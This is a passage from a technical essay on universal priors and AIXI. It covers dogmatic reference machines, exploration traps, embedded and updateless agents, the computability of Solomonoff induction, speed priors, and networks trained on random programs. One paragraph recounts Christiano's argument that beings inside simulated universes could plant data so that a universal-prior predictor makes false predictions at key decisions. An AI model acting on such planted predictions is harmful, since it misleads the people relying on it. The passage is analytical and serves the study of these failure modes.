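Leike and Hutter extend the result to agents that care about the whole infinite future. Discounting makes rewards after some step $k$ nearly irrelevant, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the dogma hold until then. So for any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI score within that margin of the policy in every environment. If its lifetime is finite, AIXI can be made to copy the policy exactly.

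### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure averages a policy's value over all the environments, using the universal prior's weights:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same mixture, since AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises this sum. If the mixtures differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original measure. This happens when the agent has a dogmatic prior whose dogma is a table of the first few thousand actions of a policy that earns as little as possible.

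Changing the measure while keeping the agent fixed can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose $a$ is AIXI's first action, and 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after $a$ and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99. A similar argument shows that for every computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal mixture on which the policy scores within that margin of the top score. Leike and Hutter note that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

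Comparing scores on a fixed measure still makes sense, because two researchers who agree on a reference machine will agree in principle on which of two agents scores higher. But a high score can't support the choice of machine, because that choice determines how agents are scored.

Like the universal predictors, AIXI is Pareto-optimal for every choice of reference machine. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose someone claims that policy $B$ improves on policy $A$ in every environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Define an environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $A$'s next action and 0 forever otherwise. $B$ does worse than $A$ in this environment. The environment is computable even if $A$ is not, because a program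 for it only has to store one finite history and one action.

### Exploration and its price

An agent stuck with the left button needs a reason to press the right one other than its current estimate of the payoff. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, adds periods of exploration to an agent that otherwise maximises expected reward. Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment of the class, whatever the reference machine. No agent can meet the stronger requirement that the shortfall itself go to zero in every environment of the class.

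An agent can also explore by Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the 7-bit dogmatic machine, about one draw in 128 avoids the bad environment, and after some of those draws the agent will press the right button. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value in stochastic environments.

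But sometimes the right button really is a trap. Until it is pressed, a world where it gives a reward of 1 for ever and a world where it gives 0 for ever can produce exactly the same observations. An agent that presses it will eventually do well in the first world but get no further reward in the second, while an agent that never presses it keeps receiving 0.1 in both. No learning method can choose between these agents, because evidence about which world they are in comes only after the press.

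Asymptotic optimality does not account for this harm. Once an agent is in a trap where every action yields no reward, every action is also the best one available, so the agent's shortfall is zero. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore satisfy weak asymptotic optimality by entering traps, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it judges very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent with the dogmatic prior believes that pressing the right button carries a 99% chance of permanent ruin. Exploration removes the dependence on the reference machine by making the agent act against its own beliefs, even though those beliefs could be right.

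Leike proves a better guarantee for environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Thompson sampling's regret, the total reward it forgoes compared with the best policy, then grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero. The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable, which an agent can't check safely.

Exploration also shows what an action does only at the time the agent takes it, whereas a counterfactual may be about an earlier time. If the agent presses the right button tomorrow and the lamp lights, it learns that the button works tomorrow. To conclude that the button would have worked yesterday, the agent has to reject the possibility that somebody connected the wire in between. A program that includes this change needs extra bits to specify when it happened, so an ordinary reference machine gives a higher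 prior probability to a program in which the button always worked. But a machine with a change at that date built in could give a higher prior probability to the program with the change, and no later press can test whether the button would have worked yesterday.

### Conditions under which the dogma fails

A short horizon protects an agent in some tasks. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. They give it a prior that is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. An agent that cares about the long run expects an average reward of 1/3 from this policy, which is far above 0.01, so it never deviates. It therefore does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds. When it can foresee that the policy is about to make a mistake, it expects a next reward close to 0, so it risks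 almost nothing by deviating. Its first correct guess then rules out the bad environment.

The protection doesn't apply in the lamp example. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 every time, so even the most short-sighted agent always has more than 0.01 to lose. Such an agent also can't plan, and planning was the reason for building AIXI instead of a predictor.

The prior also stops mattering in one class of environments. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current percept and action. The process is ergodic if, roughly, an agent can always get from any state back to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter report that an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes comes to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead over time. This condition applies to the environments the agent considers possible. AIXI's mixture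 includes traps, so a dogmatic prior can keep it in a loop even if the real world contains none. Removing the traps from the mixture prevents this, but the prior is then no longer universal, and removing them requires assuming that every mistake is reversible.

Knowing the payoffs helps too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts results by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who learn about one another by Bayes's rule. If all players see each other's actions, know their own payoffs, and give some weight to what the others actually do, they eventually play almost as if in a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to the others' real strategies. The players may still hold false beliefs about how the others would have responded to moves nobody made, but in this setting those beliefs don't lead to behaviour that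 correct beliefs would rule out. The result fails if players must also learn the payoffs. A player can then believe that any departure from habit will bring a catastrophically low reward, and so never collect the data that would correct the belief.

### Whether the dogmatic machine is contrived

Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard their machines as unnatural, and hope that such examples will guide the search for a natural one. But a rule that admits only machines with short compilers would hardly exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs 7 bits to run ordinary programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, an ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant. The policy "always press left" takes hardly any bits to describe.

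Nobody would build this machine by accident, however, and milder biases do proportionately less harm. Suppose the right button is a trap with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a reward of 1 for ever, while the left button reliably gives $v$. The agent refuses to press the right button if $v$ exceeds $1-p$. If the right button is not a trap, the agent then forgoes $1-v$, which is less than $p$. If the prior odds are 1024 to 1 against a trap, the agent forgoes less than 0.001. At even odds it can forgo up to half of the available reward, and at 127 to 1 in favour of a trap it can forgo up to 0.992. The first and last of these priors differ by about 17 bits of log odds, which is less than the length of any realistic compiler.

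The computer scientist Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that environments of this kind could gain weight without anyone rigging the machine. A short program can compute the physics of an entire universe, and some such universes might contain intelligent beings who want to influence whoever relies on the universal prior. Somewhere in their universe, they could write out a copy of the data that a predictor has seen so far, then depart from the truth when an important decision depends on it. A program that simulates their universe and reads their message would fit all of that data. Christiano thought it might even be shorter than the true program, since the beings would concentrate on data streams that matter, whereas the true program has to pick out one stream among everything in its universe. One reply is that the simulating program also has to locate the message, which may cancel that advantage,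 and nobody has calculated either length. A stronger reply is that, by dominance, if the true program takes 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, and every false prediction that the data test reduces the simulating program's weight. But that bound covers only tested predictions, so if the simulating program falsely predicts disaster after an action and the agent therefore avoids it, the program loses no weight.

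### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world it models. A real agent is part of the world, and its choices have causes there. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that predict their own actions in the same way as their observations. Such an agent assigns weights to whole universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next action and the observation that follows.

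Its actions now count as evidence. For a simple illustration with invented numbers, take two universes with equal weights. In universe $T$, the agent presses left 99% of the time and the right button is a trap. In universe $S$, it presses either button with equal probability and the right button pays well. After ten left presses, the odds in favour of $T$ are

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 926.$$

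To evaluate the right button, the agent conditions on pressing it, which has probability 0.01 in $T$ and 0.5 in $S$. The odds therefore fall by a factor of 50, to about 18.5 to 1, and the agent assigns a 95% probability to the right button being a trap. Before the first press, the same calculation would have given 2%. Since then, the agent has learned only that it doesn't usually press the right button. If the agent that usually presses left were in the good universe instead, the same ten presses would have made the right button look safer.

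*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct agent of this kind, joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's prior over sequences of alternating actions and percepts. The paper proves that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment in which each percept is an exact copy of the action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture contains the copying environment, so it always assigns that run at least a fixed positive probability, which means that joint AIXI's predictions don't dominate AIXI's.

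The prior is a semimeasure, so some of its probability goes to the possibility that no further percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions it takes. It follows that in the copying environment, the unscaled version's long-run error was to keep giving too much probability to there being no percept, rather than to the wrong percept.

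Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. The action sequence that defeats joint AIXI can't be computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. They leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. Even the positive theorem covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent takes, so it doesn't apply to predictions about the right button if the agent only presses the left one.

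They also describe a variant that predicts actions but adjusts the weights only by how well each universe predicted the percepts. It dominates the mixtures of both AIXI and joint AIXI. In the example with universes $T$ and $S$, it would leave the odds at 1 to 1 after ten left presses, which seems more sensible for a lamp.

### When the agent is part of what it predicts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the idea for several agents at once. Its basic theorem resembles the one for passive prediction. If the agent's mixture dominates the true universe, including the agent's own policy, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet because an agent that uses a mixture over all computable universes isn't itself computable, so the universe that contains it isn't in the mixture.

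One of the paper's solutions, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture over programs that may consult an oracle, an idealised source of answers that no program could compute. A program can query whether the mixture itself assigns a probability above some number $p$ to bit $b$ following history $h$. The definition is circular, so it isn't obvious that any oracle satisfies it. For example, a program could use the oracle to find which bit the mixture makes more likely, then output the other. The definition allows the oracle to answer at random when the probability equals $p$ exactly, and the paper proves that a consistent oracle then exists for every suitable prior. It also proves that the resulting predictor converges to the truth in every universe of its class.

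The paper leaves open whether there is only one such predictor for a given prior. If there are several, even choosing a specific reference machine doesn't determine the agent's beliefs. In a computable universe, the predictors would all converge on what actually happens, but the theorem doesn't require them to agree about untaken actions.

The underlying difficulty appears in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose each agent is certain that both will cooperate, so probabilities conditional on defecting are again undefined. The paper defines them by taking a limit in which both cooperate with probability $1-\delta$, both defect with probability $\delta$, and $\delta$ shrinks to zero. Defecting then implies that the other player defects, so it yields 1, while cooperating yields 2. But we could instead give the probability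 $\delta$ to the case where only this agent defects, and defecting would yield 3. Cooperation becomes certain in both limits, but cooperating is better under the first and defecting is better under the second.

The prior can also determine what the players do for ever. In another of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the same game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other having a policy drawn independently from the prior. Let $m$ be the prior weight of policies that always defect against a player who always defects. The paper shows that the agents eventually cooperate if

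$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

and otherwise defect for ever. The agents start out defecting unless $\alpha$ exceeds one half. Every matching move is then evidence that the other player is a copy, and they switch once that is more likely than not. If $m = 0.05$, the threshold is about 0.048. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they defect until the policies consistent with unbroken defection have less than about 11% of the prior weight, and then cooperate for good. If another machine shifts the odds on "copy" by 2 bits, from 1:9 to 1:36, $\alpha$ is about 0.027 and they never cooperate. In both cases their predictions converge on what actually happens.

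The paper argues that simplicity favours a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. For complicated agents, this saving could easily exceed the compiler lengths. But the threshold also depends on $m$, which includes very simple policies such as "always defect", so a few bits may still determine the outcome.

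Predicting its own actions doesn't protect an agent from dogma either. In the general setting, where agents have to learn their rewards, the paper shows that the possible stable outcomes are the same for agents that predict their own actions and agents that don't. So a fear of hell that stops an ordinary agent from trying other actions can also stop an embedded one. The paper also considers agents that plan only a few steps ahead and trust their self-predictions for the rest. A proof that they come to act optimally needs the assumption that one untypical action doesn't make those later estimates much worse, but the paper shows that Solomonoff's prior violates this assumption.

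### Choosing as if nothing had been observed

All of these agents change their weights as they observe. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent instead follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has seen since. The usual motivating example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in the same year. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

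The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the money. An agent that updates has ruled out heads, so it sees only a loss and refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss. Being the kind of agent that pays is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. With a real coin this answer hardly depends on the reference machine. The chance of one half belongs to the environment, and anyone who has watched enough tosses will agree on it.

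Now suppose the predictor uses a fixed fact about the world instead of a coin. Two candidate environments differ only in this fact, which makes the predictor pay out in one and ask for money in the other. If the two environments have equal weights on machine $U$, the calculation is unchanged and the agent hands over the $100. Paying is the better policy as long as the odds against the environment where the predictor pays out are less than 100 to 1.

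Now let another machine shift the odds against that environment by 7 bits, to 128 to 1. The value of paying becomes

$$\frac{1}{129} \times 10{,}000 - \frac{128}{129} \times 100 \approx -21.7,$$

so the agent refuses. A shift of 6 bits would have left it at about +55. The decision is certain to survive a change of machine only if the two compilers together take up 6 bits or fewer.

Here, observation can't correct the dependence on the machine, because the updateless agent deliberately uses the weights it had before observing. An agent that updates refuses on both machines, since it can already tell from the request which environment it is in.

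As a compromise, the agent could learn about the world for some time before fixing its policy, so that its weights would reflect evidence as well as program lengths. But evidence about the fact in question affects the decision just as a change of machine does. If, before fixing its policy, the agent learns something that makes the asking environment 128 times as likely as the paying one, it will refuse to pay. Whether it pays therefore depends on when it stops updating, which the convergence theorems don't determine.

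## Whether priors that can be computed keep the guarantees

No program can compute the weights that AIXI or an updateless agent would need. Anyone applying a universal prior must therefore use a computable substitute, which the proofs of convergence and bounded loss don't automatically cover.

### Why no program computes K

The proof is a version of an old paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that no phrase of under twelve words describes" has eleven words, yet it seems to describe that number.

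Suppose some program computed $K(x)$ for every string $x$. We could then build a larger program around it that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. But the larger program is itself short. It consists of the program for $K$, a loop, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. If all this comes to 10,000 bits, then a 10,000-bit program prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. (If the program for $K$ were longer than a million bits, we would use a larger number. Doubling the number adds only about one bit.)

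We can still approximate $K$ from above. We run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, so that programs that never stop don't keep us from running the others. Whenever a program outputs $x$, its length is an upper bound on $K(x)$. The lowest bound found so far eventually reaches $K(x)$, but we generally can't tell when, because a shorter program may still be running.

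This makes rankings provisional, because a search that has found a 300-bit program for $a$ and a 340-bit program for $b$ may later find a 290-bit program for $b$. Conditional complexity has the same problem, so a search for the closest world by algorithmic distance generally has no safe stopping point.

### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic that applies to every computable method of prediction. For any such method, we can build an infinite sequence in which each bit is 1 if the method, given the earlier bits, assigns 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

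Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. The estimate starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It falls to 1/3, so we write 1. It returns to 2/4, so we write 0, and then falls to 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence continues to alternate as 010101 and so on. Most people would notice this within a dozen bits, but Laplace's rule never learns to predict it, because it uses only the number of 1s and the total number of bits, not their order.

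Adding alternating sequences to the predictor's hypotheses would improve it, but the improved predictor would have its own diagonal sequence. It would lose at least one bit per step on that sequence, while the program that generates the sequence would lose none. An ideal universal prior's total loss on the same sequence would never exceed a fixed number of bits.

The universal predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The universal prior $M$ can still be approximated by a search that adds $2^{-\text{length}}$ to its estimate of $M(x)$ each time it finds another program whose output begins with $x$. These estimates only rise towards the true value. The estimate of a prediction can also fall, because a prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the estimates of both its parts rise. Suppose the search has found a total weight of 0.010 for $x$,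 of which 0.008 continues with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is 80%. If the search then finds another 0.010 of weight that continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 40%.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no cleverer method produces estimates that only rise. If one existed, we could write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of 1s must end, because an endless run is computable and the predictor would learn it. The whole sequence is also computable, yet infinitely often the predictor assigns a probability above one half to a 1 just before a 0. It would therefore fail to learn a computable sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

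The universal predictor is computable only in the limit. A program can compute estimates that eventually converge to the predictor's probability, but they can move away from it first, and nothing indicates how large the remaining error is. Someone who has to act must stop at some point and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Nobody can follow a stopping rule that isn't computable.

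### A dilemma about approximation

Defenders of universal priors answer the complaint about the choice of machine by pointing out that the priors converge as data come in, and the complaint about computability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't use both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

The Blackwell and Dubins theorem requires that any event with probability zero under one prior also have probability zero under the other. Ideal universal priors meet this condition. But a usable approximation has to be a computable probability measure, and it gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, in which every symbol is one that the approximation gave a probability of at most one half. Another approximation may well give that sequence a positive probability. If it does, the condition fails and the theorem no longer guarantees agreement.

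Let $U$ be the ordinary machine and $V$ the same machine except that it flips every output bit after the billionth. Suppose one person uses $U$ and another uses $V$, and each predicts with a mixture of all environments that have programs of up to 50 bits on their own machine and meet some limit on running time. A program for endless zeros takes 20 bits on $U$ but 60 on $V$, where it has to undo the flipping, so the second person's mixture omits it. If the data are zeros forever, and a fair coin is the only environment left in the second mixture after the billionth bit, then the first person is nearly certain of each further zero while the second keeps giving it a probability of one half. With the ideal prior on $V$, the second person would have lost at most 60 bits in total and then agreed with the first.

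Neth draws on a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. In the example, the first person becomes almost certain that the zeros will never end, while the second gives probability zero to this.

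Two people can approximate the same universal prior with different limits on time or length, so a natural reference machine wouldn't solve the problem. We also can't simply accept only approximations that rule out the same events. A universal prior was attractive because it excluded no computable sequence, but each approximation gives some computable sequence probability zero, so the accepted approximations would all exclude the same computable sequences before any data arrived.

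One reply is that one's probabilities come from the ideal prior, and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that anyone could hold such a prior. The beliefs of a person or a machine presumably depend on what they can represent and act on, and a physical system can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

A more practical reply is to average the rival priors. The average of two computable priors is also computable, and its total log loss exceeds that of the better one by at most one bit. With a thousand priors weighted equally, the excess over the best is at most ten bits. People who disagree about approximations could therefore adopt the average and add very little loss on any data. This seems good enough for most purposes when the disagreement is over what we will observe, but the average still has a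 diagonal sequence, and it doesn't resolve disagreements that are only about untaken actions.

### Using the ideal as a standard

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that the uncomputable prior could serve as a "gold standard" for methods of induction. Ideals that nobody can meet, such as perfect consistency, are common in the theory of rationality. The longer a search for programs runs, the closer its results come to the ideal prior, so the standard appears to define a direction of improvement.

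Sterkenburg doubts that it is informative to call a prediction method an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. Any computable method counts as an approximation to some universal prior, because we can build a universal machine that imitates only that method within the chosen limits, so the description gives us no information about the method. The advice to move towards the ideal leaves open which universal prior to approximate and which approximations will do better in the short run. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for treating the ideal as a standard. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to examine the assumptions in their own methods.

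The criticism is weaker once someone has fixed a machine, because closeness to that machine's prior then has consequences, some of which Li and Teng (2026) calculate in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measure an approximation by $\eta$, its expected extra log loss compared with the ideal mixture when the mixture generates the data. The approximation's total extra squared error over all time, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is at most $\eta \ln 2$, or about 0.0007 when $\eta$ is 0.001 bits.

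For a single environment, the result can be far worse. Suppose an environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and always begins with a string that the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$. Suppose also that a second predictor copies the ideal one except after that string, where its next 1,048 predictions are fifty-fifty. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the string appears, so the total expected loss added under the mixture is less than 0.001 bits. But the string always appears in this environment, and if the environment is deterministic, each fifty-fifty prediction adds one half to the squared error, for a total of 524. The ideal predictor's total is at most about 14. For a weight of $2^{-30}$, the same construction gives an error of more than half a million.

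Changing the reference machine also matters more for approximations than for ideal priors. For ideal priors, it adds at most a fixed number of bits, $c$, to the bound on loss. Li and Teng's bound for approximations adds a term proportional to $4^c\eta$. If $c$ is 25, then $4^c$ is about $10^{15}$, so an approximation that is excellent relative to one machine may have no useful guarantee relative to another. Li and Teng developed and drafted their proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them, though the construction with the rare string is simple enough to check by hand. Their theorems cover only prediction, and there is a more basic problem with actions an agent has not taken. If an agent's records contain no press of the right button, a predictor trained on them can give any answer about that button without increasing its loss.

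### Charging for running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable prior in 2002 that penalises programs for being slow as well as for being long. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it together with a variant of their own:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\,\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

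Both sums are over the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. The formula for Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, holds up to a constant factor. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution to either prior, but adding one bit to its length quarters its contribution to Schmidhuber's prior and halves its contribution to the variant. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's prior because his procedure gives long programs less time to run and also gives their output less weight.

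Two invented worlds show how the priors rank possible worlds: a simple but slow one, with a 100-bit program that takes $2^{60}$ steps, and a complex but fast one, with a 140-bit program that takes $2^{10}$ steps. Each prior gives a world a weight of $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is the world's penalty under that prior.

| Prior | Cost of the slow world | Cost of the fast world | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 100 | 140 | $2^{40}$ to 1 for the slow world |
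| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | 200 + 60 = 260 | 280 + 10 = 290 | $2^{30}$ to 1 for the slow world |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 100 + 60 = 160 | 140 + 10 = 150 | $2^{10}$ to 1 for the fast world |

Suppose both worlds fit everything the agent has seen, but the right button lights the lamp only in the slow one. If we ignore all other worlds, an agent that uses $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is almost certain that the right button works, while an agent that uses $S_{Kt}$ is 99.9% sure that it doesn't. Pressing the left button doesn't change these odds as long as the ratio between the running times stays the same.

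The reference machine still matters, and now its speed matters too. Filan and colleagues assume that the machine can imitate any other with at most polynomial slowdown. Suppose another machine needs $t^2$ steps for what takes the original $t$, and runs both programs through the same compiler. The compiler adds the same number of bits to each world, but the time penalties double, to 120 and 20 bits. Leaving out the compiler, the slow world's total under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is now 320 bits and the fast world's is 300, so the odds go from a billion to one for the slow world to a million to one against it. In the ordinary invariance theorem, the compiler lengths limit the effect of changing machines, but here the effect can keep growing with the running time.

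Penalizing running time would also cause trouble in a measure of distance between worlds. In the earlier comparison for Fine's case, the world where Nixon's button starts a war was 72 bits away, and the world where a wire breaks and history carries on was 80 bits away. The war program has to simulate physics, which might take $2^{100}$ steps, while copying a billion bits of history takes about $2^{30}$. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps puts the war at 172 bits and the broken wire at 110. The broken-wire world would then be closer, so the measure would imply that pressing the button would not have started a war.

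For prediction, the speed priors keep much of the ideal guarantee. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ makes at most on the order of $\log n$ errors in $n$ predictions of any deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, whereas the ideal prior would make only finitely many. For random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the extra loss of $S_{Kt}$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the average extra loss per prediction shrinks to zero. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has the same logarithmic guarantee for deterministic sequences, but nobody had proved a useful one for random sources. It penalizes program length twice, which adds a term for the source's randomness to the bound, and for a fair coin this term grows in proportion to the amount of data.

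The known methods take exponential time to compute $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time to compute $S_{Kt}$, the variant with the better guarantee. On sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, they need only polynomial time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time in general, again by Putnam's argument. If one could, it would have a diagonal sequence computable in polynomial time, which is the kind of sequence it should learn.

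The speed priors also assume that data are unlikely to take long to compute. Filan and colleagues show that under $S_{Kt}$ all strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. Someone who uses this prior therefore starts with odds of roughly a trillion to one or more against data that take over a trillion steps to compute.

### Working with a smaller class

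Jorma Rissanen published the minimum description length principle, which researchers also use to infer causes, in 1978. In its simplest form, it selects from a chosen class the model $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) relates the principle to Solomonoff's theory through data compression and tries to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

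The code for the models takes the place of the reference machine. Running time doesn't count, so the principle ranks the 100-bit world above the 140-bit one if both are in the class and fit the data equally well. A statistician who admits only fast models excludes the slow world. Selecting one model also discards the uncertainty that a mixture keeps. In the lamp example, selecting the 20-bit rule over the 30-bit rule raises the predicted probability that the right button works from the mixture's 99.9% to 100%.

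This method also has a weaker guarantee for prediction. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter proved in 2005 that its predictions still converge to the truth if the true source is in a countable class. But their bound on the total error grows in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the source's weight, while a mixture's bound grows with $\ln(1/w)$. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, the bounds are about a million and about 14, up to constant factors.

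Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, keeps the whole mixture by choosing a class with a convenient structure. Each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and how many it looks at can depend on what they are. At each point in the tree, the method gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back:

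$$P_w = \tfrac{1}{2}P_e + \tfrac{1}{2}P_w^{0}P_w^{1}.$$

Here $P_e$ is the probability of the data at this point if the tree stops there, and $P_w^0$ and $P_w^1$ are the weighted probabilities at the two branches, which the method calculates the same way down to a maximum depth. This recursion computes an exact sum over an enormous number of trees, in time proportional to the length of the data times the depth.

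Trees with fewer branches get more weight. If each bit's probability depends on exactly the previous two bits and the maximum depth is greater than two, Willems and colleagues' bound puts the total extra loss over a million predictions at about 47 bits. The maximum depth and the encoding of observations as bits take the place of the reference machine. The method gives no weight to a rule that changes after the billionth observation, because a tree's branches can't depend on the date. This rules out grue by assumption, but it would rule out green instead if the observations were recorded with every bit after the billionth flipped.

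The length and speed of the fastest or shortest program make no difference here. A fast world gets some weight if its rule depends only on recent bits, even if the rule is complicated. If the slow world outputs something like the binary digits of π, no tree describes it, and the method will probably treat the digits as coin flips.

The chance that the right button lights the lamp is easy to calculate if a tree can depend only on the current action. Half the weight then goes to ignoring which button was pressed and half to taking it into account. All ten presses were on the left, so both options give ten lit lamps the same probability and the weights stay equal. The method estimates chances by adding one half to each count. If the button makes no difference, the chance that the right one lights the lamp is 10.5/11, or 95.5%. If it does make a difference, there are no data on the right button,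 and the chance is 50%. The average is about 73%, and after a million left presses it would be 75%. The remaining doubt comes entirely from the two default settings of one half.

### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn a prior from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them on a small universal machine, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. The predictions would converge to those of a universal prior if the data were unlimited, the network could represent the ideal mixture, and the training method could find it. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

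Their machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions. They ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes, trained each version three times, and tested them on 6,000 sequences. They also trained networks on data from context trees, where context tree weighting makes the best possible predictions and so provides an exact standard of comparison.

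On the tree data, the largest transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) matched context tree weighting. On the machine's output, larger networks did better, and all of them beat a loose limit calculated from the programs that generated the data. Networks trained on that output were also slightly more accurate than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal, and they tested only prediction.

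The network's design, its training and the sampling of programs together take the place of the reference machine. By changing how they sampled programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues got 137 times as many interesting ones, and they proved that changes of this kind preserve universality in the ideal case. Adjusting the sampling amounts to choosing another machine, as does replacing a fair coin with a biased one. If programs were limited to 1,000 steps, the training data would exclude the slow world from the speed-prior example and also the fast one, which exceeds the limit by 24 steps. A trained network's predictions for either world would depend on how it generalises, which no theorem determines.

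Li and Teng's results suggest how to use this freedom. If designers reserve 1% of the training data for an important family of tasks, the approximation error in the bound for that family is multiplied by only 100, however rare the family was under the original prior. For a single environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the factor would be about a million. But someone has to decide which tasks are important, much as a subjective Bayesian decides which hypotheses are likely.

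### World models written as programs

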